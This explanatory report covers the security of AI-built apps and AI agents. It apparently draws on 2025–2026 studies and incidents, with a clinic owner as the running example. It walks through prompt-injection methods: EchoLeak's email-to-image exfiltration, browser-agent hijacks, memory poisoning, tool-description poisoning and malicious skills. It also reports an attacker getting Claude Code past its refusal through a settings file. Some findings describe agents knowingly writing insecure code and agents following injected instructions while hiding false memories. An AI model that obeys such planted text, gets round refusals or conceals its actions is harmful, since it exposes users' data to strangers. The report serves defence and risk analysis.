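The models are improving. In Endor Labs' tests, about 42% of the working code from the newer versions of Fable and OpenAI's model was also secure, up from about 30% for the previous versions. More than half of the newer models' working code still had an exploitable flaw.

Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), also from a security vendor, finds no such progress. The average security pass rate has stayed at about 56% across more than 100 models tested over four years, and GPT-5.5 scored highest in the latest round, at 68%. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) explains that models complete a single function, which the company's scanner checks for known flaws. Completing one function is a much narrower task than building an app. The average across so many models can also stay flat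 while the best ones improve.

The overall scores probably overstate how well the models handle the decisions that matter most to the clinic. Wu and colleagues found that agents handled memory safety best, with 34% of attempts both working and secure. The figure was 18% for access control and 0.7%, or one attempt in 144, for information exposure, where the code must withhold data that a visitor shouldn't see. A careful programmer checks the size of an input in any program, but an agent can't tell from a plain request which records are private. It would have to work that out from how people will use the app.

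### Asking for secure code

The last row of the table shows that adding one sentence asking for secure code nearly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Two other models gained about 16 points, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro barely changed. Zhao and colleagues found that hints about the vulnerability did not solve the problem for the models they tested in 2025, so newer models may be better at acting on such requests. Even with the added sentence, most tasks remained insecure, and information exposure still scored near the bottom.

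Deng and colleagues recreated the situations in which 70 of the vulnerabilities in their study had first appeared, and had an agent redo the work three times under each of eight conditions. With a short, non-expert request, the same or a similar flaw came back in 26% of runs. Adding that the code should be "ready for production" cut this to 11%, and giving the agent a set of security instructions cut it to 12%. Asking the agent to review its own changes (24%) or using a stronger model (26%) made little difference.

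A detailed request with technical instructions raised the rate to 46%. Based on their logs, the agents appeared to follow the details literally and use their own judgement less. A non-programmer who copies technical instructions to sound more professional could end up with a less secure app.

In about a fifth of the runs that reproduced a flaw, the agent acknowledged the risk in its log but wrote the insecure code anyway, often with a comment or warning attached. These notes might alert a programmer who reads the code, but they do little for someone who looks only at the finished page. Palmer and Wiz both argue for secure defaults, which would not require users to know what to ask for.

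### Do people trust the code too much?

In an early study of AI coding assistants, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those who could use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model wrote less secure code than the others and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Within the AI group, people who trusted the assistant less wrote code with fewer vulnerabilities.

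*Lost at C* (Sandoval et al., 2023) found a smaller effect among 58 student programmers working on one low-level task. Students with AI produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than students without it.

Both studies used models that are now very old, and both tested people who could program and so could at least read the assistant's suggestions. The clinic owner can't read the code, so their only evidence of the app's quality is that it works. The benchmarks show that working code is often insecure. In Endor Labs' test, only 43% of the Fable 5.1 patches that worked were also secure.

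### Invented package names

Programs usually rely on packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that anyone can publish in a public registry under an unused name. Models sometimes call for a package that doesn't exist, because the name sounds plausible. Ordinarily the installation fails and the agent tries something else. But an attacker who knows that models tend to invent a particular name can publish malicious code under that name. The installation then succeeds, so no error reveals the mistake.

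Spracklen and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models generate 576,000 code samples. About 5% of the packages referenced in code from commercial models did not exist, compared with about 22% for open models. The average across all 16 models was nearly one in five, but TechTarget's *Research shows the vibe coding security crisis CIOs can't ignore* attributes that rate to OpenAI's GPT models.

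The attack depends on models inventing the same package names repeatedly, which they often did. When the researchers reran prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of those names appeared in all ten repeats. An attacker can therefore find names to register by asking a model for code many times. The models in the study are old, and today's agents may invent fewer names. A programmer might notice an unfamiliar package and look up who published it, but a person using an app builder may never see a list of packages.

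### Are human programmers any better?

The benchmarks don't show whether AI writes less secure code than human programmers, because their tasks come largely from code that people got wrong. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, human programmers had introduced a vulnerability when they first wrote each feature, so their first attempts would have scored zero. Neither Claude Fable 5.1's 37.4% on the extended version nor the low scores are therefore evidence that AI is better or worse than a human programmer. Some of the agents' mistakes also came from people. Wu and colleagues saw models reproduce the original project's code from memory, including its vulnerability.

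Deng and colleagues present their figures alongside data from OWASP, a non-profit that tracks common weaknesses in web applications. OWASP found broken access control in 3.74% of applications, while Deng and colleagues found it in 64% of theirs. The researchers warn against comparing these figures directly, because the datasets cover different things and used different methods to find flaws. Their audit used four AI auditors and two human reviewers, who will find problems that a routine scan misses. A fair comparison would put similar human-written apps through the same audit.

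According to figures from the security company Apiiro, cited by TechTarget, developers using AI shipped code three to four times faster and produced about ten times as many security findings. If both numbers are right, a given amount of code had roughly three times as many findings as before. But these are a vendor's figures, and a "finding" is whatever its tools flag, which may not be exploitable.

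Even if AI's first drafts were as secure as a professional's, apps built by non-programmers would probably still be less secure, because a professional's code often goes through review and testing that catch some mistakes before release. Haynes estimates that checking one AI-written patch takes an engineer half an hour and costs $50, while each secure fix cost about $10 in model use. A software company may pay for that check, but the clinic owner is unlikely to know that the app needs one.

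Many of the people who made these apps would not realistically have hired a professional instead. Without an app builder, the clinic might have kept its bookings in a paper diary or a spreadsheet on one computer, neither of which a stranger in another country could query. The number of new apps therefore matters as much as the error rate. If 1% (an invented figure) of Lovable's 100,000 new apps a day ended up holding real people's data, and a tenth of those had the flaw that Palmer found, that would add 100 exposed databases every day.

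## Instructions hidden in what an assistant reads

The clinic owner could also expose patients' data without building an app. Suppose the owner connects an AI assistant to the clinic's mailbox and asks it to summarise the day's messages. The model then receives text from three sources:

| Text | Who wrote it | What it contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System instructions | The company that runs the assistant | Help with mail, and keep patients' details private |
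| Request | The clinic owner | Summarise today's messages |
| Outside content | Anyone who knows the clinic's address | A question about opening hours, then a sentence telling the assistant to forward the patient list |

The assistant's software joins all this into one long text, and the model extends it one token at a time. The new tokens might form a summary or a tool call that forwards the patient list. The software runs the call with the owner's permissions, and nothing in the call shows whether the owner or the stranger wanted it.

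Markers between the parts of the input don't reliably prevent this kind of prompt injection, because they are more text in the same stream. Developers also train models to put the system instructions and the user's request ahead of anything in an email, which makes a model less likely to follow instructions hidden in the email but doesn't guarantee that it won't.

### Why the victim need not make a mistake

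In a direct injection, the attacker types instructions to the model. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* gives the example of Kevin Liu, a Stanford student who got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions. That was awkward for Microsoft, but Liu did not gain access to anyone else's data.

In an indirect injection, an attacker who has no access to the assistant writes instructions into something it will read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate adds a sentence to their CV that the recruiter can't see, telling the model to approve the candidate.

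A phishing email works only if the recipient makes a mistake, such as typing a password into a fake page. An assistant reads the mail because the owner asked it to, so the owner can lose data while using the product as intended. Training staff to spot suspicious messages doesn't help much if the assistant reads them first.

### EchoLeak, from email to stolen data

The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Researchers at Aim Labs built a working demonstration in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct how it worked:

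1. The attacker emails an employee. The message reads like an ordinary business request to a person, so Microsoft's injection detector lets it through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot searches the employee's mail and files for relevant material and picks up the attacker's email along with confidential documents.
3. Following the email's instructions, Copilot writes an answer containing an image, and puts confidential details into the image's web address. It doesn't mention the email.
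4. The employee's software loads the image automatically, which sends the address, and the details in it, to the attacker's server.

Microsoft had defences at the later stages too. Copilot removed outside links from its answers but missed one way of writing them. The software loaded images only from approved sites, so the researchers sent the request through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list. The employee would have seen at most a broken image.

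Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email or follow a link. The employee still has to ask Copilot something that leads it to retrieve the email.

Aim Labs reported the flaw privately, Microsoft deployed a fix in May 2025, and the details were published in June. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's statement that no attacker had obtained customers' data. Data was stolen only in the researchers' demonstration, but Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection being used for concrete data theft in a working product. Similar demonstrations already existed, and Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, counts about a dozen earlier products with the same kind of flaw, in which data leaked when the user clicked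 a link.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

A system is open to this kind of theft if it can access private data, reads text that an attacker may have written, and can send information out. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, because the attacker then has nothing to steal, no way to give the system orders, or no way to get the data out.

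The route by which data leaves an assistant can be easy to overlook. Copilot could leak data by loading an image, though a cautious administrator might have concluded that it couldn't leak anything because it couldn't send email on its own. The route is much more obvious in a mail assistant, since sending messages is one of its main jobs.

A non-specialist can also assemble the combination gradually. The clinic owner might connect the patient files in March, the mailbox in May and web browsing in June. Each connection is useful and looks harmless, and the owner may never see a warning that the three together are more dangerous than any one of them.

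The trifecta covers data theft, but hidden instructions can cause other kinds of harm. A stranger's email could make an assistant delete messages without sending any data out, and a web page could make a shopping assistant recommend a bad product even if the assistant has no private information about the user.

### The browser attacks of July 2026

AI browsers and AI browser extensions can click and type on sites where the user is logged in. An ordinary browser stops a page in one tab from reading the user's webmail in another. An agent that works across tabs can carry information between them, which undermines that protection.

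In early July 2026, researchers at the security company LayerX described an attack called BioShocking. A malicious page sets up a fictional game, and an AI agent reading the page treats risky real actions as moves in the game. The targets included OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's browser extension, according to The Hacker News' *New BioShocking Attack Tricks AI Browsers Into Leaking User Credentials*. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover New BioShocking Attack That Tricks AI Browsers* (2026) warned that users of these products could lose personal information and passwords.

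Another July attack, on Anthropic's extension Claude for Chrome, used faked mouse clicks instead of hidden text. The extension offers nine preset tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. Manifold Security found that another extension could start these tasks because Claude for Chrome never checked whether a person had clicked.

The victim would need to have installed a rogue extension that can run code on Claude's website. By default, Claude also asks for approval before it reads anything. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 in that mode and 9.6 for users who had switched on "Act without asking". Manifold reported the flaw in May, and it was still there in mid-July, eight versions later.

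Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, groups this attack with three others from the same ten days or so and argues that they share one flaw. In each case somebody else gets to use the access that the user gave an agent, but the causes differ in ways that affect defence. Claude for Chrome had an ordinary software bug, made more serious by what the extension could reach. Manifold's researchers said that one line of code would reject the faked clicks, but no fix that small would make an agent immune to a page like BioShocking's.

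In August, Zenity Labs showed that attackers could take over five AI browsers through ordinary content such as an email, calendar invitation or web page, according to Notebookcheck. Zenity had first demonstrated the attack on Comet in March. SecurityWeek reports that a single comment planted in an X thread could hijack Atlas without a click from the user. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reported in September that one malicious extension could take control of the AI features in five products. Meanwhile, companies were offering these agents to more people. In late August, Anthropic took its extension out of beta and released it to all paying customers. GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026) describes the extension as having built-in defences against prompt injection.

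### Planting false memories

An injection normally stops working when the conversation ends, unless it gets into the long-term memory where many personal agents save facts and preferences. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, assumes that the attacker can insert one piece of text into one session but can't change anything else, and that all the user's later requests are innocent.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, July 2026) gives the example of an email from an attacker saying that a colleague has a new address. The agent saves the address, and when the user later asks it to write to that colleague, the message goes to the attacker. Fraudsters have long sent people fake changes of contact or bank details, but a person might remember that the new address came from an odd email, while the agent may have saved only the address.

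Torres and colleagues tested 16 such scenarios on five memory systems, each running with four models. The systems stored the false information about 98% of the time, which is unsurprising because most of them save nearly everything they read. Agents then acted on the false memory about 60% of the time, which is a more telling result. The models were mostly small and cheap, and the researchers had adapted the memory systems to work as personal assistants with simulated email.

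In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, also published in July, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a real mail server, stronger models and a stricter test. An attack counted as successful only if the agent saved the false memory, gave the user no hint of it, and acted on it in a later session. Their attack, MemGhost, met all three conditions in 87.5% of cases on OpenClaw, a popular personal agent, running GPT-5.4. Antipov (2026) reports in *Один имейл — и ИИ-помощник уже врёт вам* that even a model trained to ignore outside instructions saved the false data 49% of the time.

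The attacker can send only one email, doesn't see how the agent reacts, and doesn't know which model it uses. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues made up for this by training a separate model to write the emails, rewarding it when its messages fooled a practice agent on their own computers. Building such a tool takes real expertise, but people without that expertise could use the finished model, which writes a complete attack email from a description of the false memory. If someone released a tool like this, less skilled attackers could carry out memory attacks, much as ARTEX let people run intrusions they hadn't designed.

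Users have little chance of noticing hidden instructions. Some agents check the mailbox on a schedule while users are away and notify them only if something seems urgent. OpenClaw keeps its memories in readable text files, but people talk to it through a chat window and rarely open the files.

A filter that inspects information before the agent saves it could help, and Torres and colleagues used one to sharply reduce the success of their own attack. *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark with 1,227 hand-checked cases, found that existing filters were much less effective against anything subtler than a plainly false statement. Its cases include false information that the attacker splits into several pieces, and memories that have no effect until a particular situation arises.

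### Why it may be harder to fix than SQL injection

SQL injection, named after the language many databases use, is an older flaw in which a database runs text that a visitor typed into a web form. It has been known for nearly 30 years. Programmers can prevent it by always sending the command and the visitor's text separately, without having to guess what attackers will type.

David C argues that a language model doesn't process instructions and data differently. It only predicts the next token from all the text so far, so he thinks prompt injection may never have a complete remedy. He prefers to see the model as a "confused deputy", a program that someone without authority can trick into using its authority for them. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and suggests that some systems shouldn't use them if their owners can't accept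 the remaining risk.

The argument shows that today's models come with no guarantee, but it doesn't show how rare failures could become. A model that predicts tokens can still be extremely reliable at many tasks, and better training might make successful injections very rare. But attackers deliberately look for the exceptions. David C points out that they can rephrase an instruction in endless ways, so blocking known phrases achieves little.

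The claim that prompt injection "may be worse" than SQL injection concerns the remedy and what could happen if companies build models into everything before addressing the risk. A single prompt injection isn't necessarily more damaging, since a single SQL injection can already expose an entire database. According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, because websites had adopted databases without protecting them. It took years of breaches before safe defaults became common.

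### How often the attacks succeed

*Voluntary Servitude* (2026) tested four browser agents that anyone could use. The researchers put a poisoned review page online and asked each agent 20 times for a recommendation. One version of the page contained plain injected instructions, and a newer version disguised the attack as a safety warning.

| Test | System | What the attacker could do | What counted as success | Success rate |
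| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Voluntary Servitude* | Microsoft Edge with Copilot | Post one fixed page | The agent recommends the attacker's listing | Plain 20%, warning 100% |
| *Voluntary Servitude* | Perplexity's Comet | Same | Same | Plain 0%, warning 60% |
| *Voluntary Servitude* | OpenAI's Codex browser | Same | Same | Plain 0%, warning 20% |
| *Voluntary Servitude* | Brave's assistant | Same | Same | Plain 100%, warning 100% |
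| Zhang, Zhao and colleagues | OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 | Send one email per case, with no feedback from the target | The agent saves the false memory, hides it and later acts on it | 87.5% |
| Zhang, Zhao and colleagues | An agent built on Claude Code, with Sonnet 4.6 | Same | Same | 71.4% |
| Torres and colleagues | Five memory systems, mostly with small models | Send one message per trial, with no feedback from the target | The agent later acts on the false memory | About 60% |

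These rates describe well-prepared attacks, because researchers who propose an attack report one that works. The average hostile email probably succeeds much less often. The memory tests also used models that AI companies have since replaced. The harms differ in severity too, since a biased recommendation harms the user much less than a stolen mailbox does.

A low attack success rate in a test can also mislead. Comet resisted the plain attack in all 20 attempts, but a different wording succeeded 60% of the time. Even for the plain attack, 20 failed attempts don't prove that the true success rate is zero. An attack that works 14% of the time would still fail 20 times in a row in about one run in 20.

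None of these attackers could see the target's response and try again. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injections aimed at browser agents, argues that a fixed set of attacks understates what an attacker can do, and adds a test in which an automated attacker revises its attempts after feedback. Public competitions such as Tensor Trust and LLMail-Inject also let human contestants use feedback to refine their attacks. A test result therefore means little unless the report also says how many attempts the attacker made and what the attacker learned from each one.

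Ratings by the security industry are weaker evidence still. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) says in its headline that only 11% of agents "survive a single hostile document". The underlying report, the AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ), scored 100 agents on how many ways an attacker could reach them, how much damage they could do, and what protections they had. Eleven were rated as having both high exposure and strong defences. These ratings assess the agents' design and don't measure how often a hostile document would take over the other 89. The article also describes an AI agent that broke into more than 600 firewalls with no human operator. This looks like a garbled version of the FortiGate campaign, in which AWS found a person directing the work.

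### Why a 1% success rate is not low enough

If each hostile document has a probability p of succeeding, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of n documents succeeds is:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For 100 documents that each succeed 1% of the time, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Success rate per document | 10 documents | 100 documents | 1,000 documents |
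| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

To keep the chance below 5% over 100 hostile documents, an assistant would have to resist all but about one in 2,000.

The outcomes may not be independent. If one email fails against an assistant, 99 copies of it will often fail for the same reason. In the extreme case where 1% of assistants obey every hostile email and the rest obey none, the clinic owner's risk stays at 1% however many emails arrive. But the expected harm to the public doesn't fall, because an attacker who sends one email to each of 100,000 people can expect about 1,000 successes whether or not the outcomes are independent. An attacker who changes the wording after each failure could do better than the formula suggests.

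David C recommends that organisations record failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries to get an attack right and the failures can alert defenders. A company's security team might notice them, but a clinic with no technical staff probably wouldn't unless the assistant's maker monitored them on its behalf.

### How common real attacks are

Some people, many of them marketers, are already trying to hide instructions in what AI assistants read outside the laboratory. Microsoft (2026) found many links, presented as helpful buttons, that open an assistant with a prompt already filled in. Part of the prompt tells the assistant to remember a particular company as the best in its field. AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions* reports that Microsoft counted more than 50 examples from 31 companies in 14 industries, all from links in emails over 60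 days.

Unlike EchoLeak, these links work only if the user clicks them. They get around defences that treat outside content as untrusted, because the instruction reaches the model as if the user had typed it. Microsoft counted attempts, so its figures don't show how many assistants saved the recommendation or how many people bought something because of it.

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are also developing tools to target AI agents. *BrowseSafe++* dates its injections by when a working product detected them, and *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) cites surveys by Unit 42 and Google of injections on live websites. An injection on a web page does nothing unless an agent with useful access reads the page and follows the injected instructions.

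Documented losses remain limited. Microsoft knew of no customer who lost data through EchoLeak, and the browser and memory attacks of July were all researchers' demonstrations. Quasa's *AI Agents Can Retain Poisoned Web Claims for Months* (2026) reports no evidence of widespread commercial exploitation of poisoned memories. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* says that some well-known success rates for memory attacks came from idealised conditions, and that researchers have studied realistic conditions much less.

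Some losses have probably gone unnoticed. An EchoLeak victim would have seen a broken image, and someone whose agent sends a file to the wrong address might never connect it with an email from two months earlier. But hidden losses are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Criminals can still get data with reused passwords or from an app whose database has no access rules, and both methods are more reliable than an email that may not fool an assistant. Prompt injection will become more attractive as those easier methods stop working and more people give agents access to their mail, files and money.

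## AI tools installed without specialist oversight

People who give an agent access to their mail, files and money often set it up alone. In a company with an IT department, several people normally review new software before anyone uses it, but an employee who installs an AI tool on a work laptop can bypass that review.

| Step | What the person does | The specialist's check that disappears |
| --- | --- | --- |
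| Installing the tool | Downloads it and accepts the default settings | Whether outsiders can reach it over the internet, and who will install security updates |
| Connecting accounts | Approves access to mail, calendars and files | Whether the tool needs that much access, and who will withdraw it when the employee leaves |
| Storing keys | Pastes in passwords and API keys, or lets the tool find them | Where the tool keeps them, and whether it encrypts them |
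| Installing add-ons | Picks them from a public store | Who wrote them, what they do, and what changes in later versions |
| Entering data | Pastes in contracts or customer records | What the provider may keep, for how long, and for what purpose |

The clinic owner has no IT department, so nobody made these checks before AI either. A large company employs people to make them, but they can't check a tool they don't know about.

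### What OpenClaw could reach

OpenClaw, a personal agent that spread in early 2026, had problems at most of these steps. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger started it as an experiment. It runs on the owner's computer, takes requests through WhatsApp and other messaging apps, and keeps working until the task is done.

To function as designed, the AI assistant OpenClaw needs access to its owner's passwords and API keys, browser history and cookies, and all files and folders on the computer, according to Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis*. An owner can presumably grant less access, but then the assistant can do less.

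MITRE (2026), which maintains the ATT&CK catalogue, found that OpenClaw could delete files, use stored credentials and send data out without asking for approval. OpenClaw also stored the owner's commands, text from web pages and the output of add-ons in the same memory, without marking which was which.

One flaw in the OpenClaw agent let an attacker take over the owner's computer if the owner clicked a single link. The attacker's page connected to the agent through the owner's browser and turned off the agent's requests for confirmation. It then escaped the sandbox and ran commands directly on the computer. OpenClaw released a patch on January 29, three days before the flaw became public. SecurityWeek reports that researchers soon found the fix incomplete, and that the next version closed the remaining hole. Without an IT department to push both urgent updates to every machine, individual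 owners have to find out about them on their own.

Steinberger thinks critics have exaggerated the danger. He writes on OpenClaw's blog that the project received 1,309 security reports between January 10 and April 30 and closed 746 of them as invalid. Of the 109 reports labelled critical, only 14 held up. Even so, the project accepted and published 535 reports, or almost five a day.

The OpenClaw project itself decides which security reports are valid, and rejects those that describe intended behaviour. For example, Steinberger says OpenClaw is built for "one trusted person per agent", so colleagues who share an agent also share its access to tools. He says this is by design, "not a hidden auth bug". That's a fair defence of the code, but an office manager who sets up one agent for the whole team may not know that each agent is meant for one person.

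ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the security company Trail of Bits later confirmed 24 flaws in OpenClaw, two of high severity and none critical, and that its developers fixed all those that needed action.

### How many installations were exposed

By default, OpenClaw accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. Owners who run it on a rented server, or who want to use its control page from another device, have to set up remote access. The project recommends using an encrypted tunnel, but many owners put the control page directly on the internet.

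Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) counted 21,639 such pages on January 31, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. SecurityScorecard, another company, counted 40,214, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. SecurityScorecard's total had passed 135,000 by February 12 (Constantinescu, 2026, *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*). Censys had confirmed 63,070 by March 31 (longform.social, 2026).

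These figures don't form a trend because the two companies count differently. Constantinescu describes the 135,000 as a sharp jump from counts reported earlier the same day, so much of the increase probably came from the scanning rather than new owners. An owner who closes the exposed port also drops out of the count, even if other services on the same machine are still open to attack.

Most of the control pages Censys found required a token, which works like a password. A stranger could see that OpenClaw was running but couldn't use it without the token or a software flaw to exploit. SecurityScorecard called 63% of the installations it observed vulnerable but linked only 1,493 of them to known vulnerabilities, so it presumably used a broader definition of "vulnerable".

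Installations that were both exposed and misconfigured were at much greater risk. Jamieson O'Reilly, a penetration tester, warned that outsiders could read such an agent's whole configuration file, including every credential it used (Krebs on Security, 2026). MITRE describes a researcher who found hundreds of exposed control pages in January. He or she obtained credentials for connected applications and gained full control of the container running the agent by typing requests into the chat window. None of these sources establishes how many of the tens of thousands of pages allowed this kind of access.

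OpenClaw later brought in O'Reilly as its lead security adviser. Version 2.0, released at the end of August, will not complete a network installation that would leave the agent exposed without a login, according to *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026). Automating this check is useful because the owner doesn't need to know what a port is.

The same version made other steps easier but did less to make them safe. Setup now begins by searching the computer for the owner's existing AI accounts and keys. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register, says OpenClaw's new store for secrets doesn't encrypt them and its new sandbox for untrusted code is off by default.

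### Malicious add-ons in OpenClaw's store

An add-on is third-party code or instructions that extend an agent. OpenClaw's main add-ons are skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with code. People share them through a public store called ClawHub. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* counted 48,682 skills from 17,130 authors there in March 2026.

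According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), people could publish a skill with one instruction file and an account more than a week old, without proving their identity.

The security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills in the store around the start of February. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports that 341 were malicious, 335 of them from what looked like a single campaign. They were disguised as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube summarisers or Google Workspace tools. Their professional-looking documentation included a step to install another program first, which was malware, often the kind that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Some of the fakes Koi found later were disguised as security scanners.

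| When | Who counted | Malicious skills |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About February 1 | Koi, out of 2,857 skills | 341 (12%) |
| Early February | Bitdefender, among the skills it analysed | About 17% |
| By February 5 | A team cited in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* | At least 1,184, from twelve accounts |
| February 16 | Koi, out of more than 10,700 skills | 824 (under 8%) |

The count of 1,184 skills on February 5 is higher than Koi's count of 824 eleven days later, so the two teams must have counted differently. Scanners vary widely in what they flag as malicious. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) compares three scanning tools. Of the skills flagged as malicious, over 80% were flagged by just one tool, not necessarily the same one each time, and only 0.69% were flagged by all three. The store certainly had hundreds of malicious skills, but the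 precise percentage depends on the scanner.

None of these figures is a count of victims, and download numbers are a poor substitute because the attackers inflated downloads and ratings to push their skills above legitimate ones. MITRE describes a researcher's demonstration skill that passed 4,000 downloads within an hour, after the researcher exploited weaknesses in the store's interface. Non-specialists would naturally use downloads and ratings to choose a skill.

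In February, OpenClaw began sending every new skill to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service that also has a language model summarise what the code does. Its skill store approves skills rated benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It rescans all skills daily. OpenClaw acknowledged that a skill could still contain plain-language instructions for an agent to do harm, which wouldn't match any virus signature.

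Unit 42 (2026) then looked for malicious skills that had got past the new screening between February and May, and found five. One came with 22 MB of padding, because many scanners skip very large files. Another posed as a financial adviser. Before answering any question, it fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website, with links that earned the publisher a commission. By editing the list, the publisher could change what agents recommended long after their owners had installed the skill. A skill can do this without containing any malware for a scanner to detect.

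Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so its count of five, though small for a store of that size, doesn't show how common malicious skills are. OpenClaw deleted all five. The screening also wrongly marked some skills as suspicious, and the project handled about 460 appeals from their authors in one month. Stricter rules would catch more attackers but also give users more false warnings to ignore.

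Even a perfect check at installation would miss malicious code added later. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* described attackers who copied skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. Attackers can also corrupt code that a tool depends on, as happened in early 2026 with Axios, a programming library unrelated to the news outlet. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* says that incident affected OpenClaw installations.

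### How a tool server can redirect an agent

Agents can also get tools from a tool server, which is a program that offers them functions such as searching a database or booking a room. Many servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that lets an agent use a new server without custom programming. A typical exchange has four steps:

1. The agent's software asks the server what tools it has.
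2. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and a description of the inputs it needs.
3. The software puts these descriptions into the text that the model reads, and the model uses them to choose a tool and fill in the inputs.
4. The server runs the tool and returns a result, which the model also reads.

The server's owner therefore writes part of the model's input. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) points out that the protocol sets no limit on the length or content of a tool's description, and that agent software inserts the description into that input word for word. The descriptions of the tool's inputs and the results it returns get no more checking. An attacker can put a prompt injection in any of the three.

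Suppose the clinic owner connects a server that looks up public holidays, so that the assistant doesn't book anyone on Christmas Day. An honest description of the tool would say that it returns the holidays for a given country, but a false one could add that it needs the names and phone numbers of everyone with an appointment that week. An assistant that relies on the false description would send the patients' details to whoever runs the server, in what looks like a normal request.

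*MCPGuard* (2025) describes two more dangerous variants. In the first, the tool's description contains a rule that supposedly applies to every tool, such as a requirement that the agent always run this one first. The model reads all the descriptions when it plans a task, so one malicious server can affect how the agent uses the legitimate ones. The owner could lose data without ever asking about holidays. In the second variant, the server is harmless until people rely on it, and then its operator changes it remotely.

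A specialist could read the descriptions before connecting a server and check them for changes after each update, but the clinic owner probably chose the server by its name.

### Configuration files and model files

Coding agents load settings from files inside the project they are working on. These settings control how the agent behaves, and some can start other programs. Anyone who opens a project from the internet may be loading a stranger's settings.

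Check Point Research found three ways to exploit this in Claude Code. One ran an attacker's commands before the developer could read them. Another started a tool server without the usual request for consent. The third sent the agent's traffic to the attacker's server, which could reveal the developer's API key before the prompt to trust the project appeared. The two flaws with official vulnerability numbers now have patches. Check Point thinks other coding agents with similar files, including Cursor and GitHub Copilot, may have the same weakness.

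Settings files can also change which requests a model carries out. Check Point describes an attacker who broke into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. Claude at first refused to help, but the attacker then put a long set of penetration-testing notes in a file that Claude Code reads at the start of every session, and Claude followed it in later sessions. This attacker was deceiving their own agent, but a file in a downloaded project reaches the model in the same way.

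Model files can also carry malicious code. Some formats store instructions for rebuilding the model in memory alongside its numbers, which someone downloading an open-weight model might not expect. Pickle, a common format for Python programs, runs these instructions whenever somebody loads the file, and an attacker can add their own. The added instructions run with the user's permissions before the model has answered any questions, and the model may still work perfectly afterwards.

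Safer file formats help but don't remove the problem. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2025 flaw in Keras, a popular machine learning library, that let attackers run code through its supposedly safe file format, even with safe mode on. The model-sharing site Hugging Face added a detection rule for the flaw, but other scanners on the site were still missing it weeks later. Like the scanners on ClawHub, they looked mainly for known attacks.

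Digregorio and colleagues built a tool that monitors what a model does to the computer while it loads and runs. A model rarely needs to start other programs or contact a website, so such behaviour stands out. The tool raised no false alarms on 77,974 models from Hugging Face and caught every attack they tested. But attackers haven't yet had a reason to design around it, and most people who download a model have never heard of such tools.

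### An agent built by somebody else's link

Even when an IT department has approved a product, employees may use it to create agents the department never sees. For example, OpenAI's Workspace Agent Builder lets people describe an agent in ordinary language, then sets it up, connects it to apps such as Outlook or Slack, and can run it on a schedule.

Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 1* explains how an attacker could do all this with one link. The builder accepted a description inside a web address and began to act on it as soon as the page opened. The victim only had to click the link, provided they were logged in to ChatGPT, had access to the builder and had previously connected at least one app.

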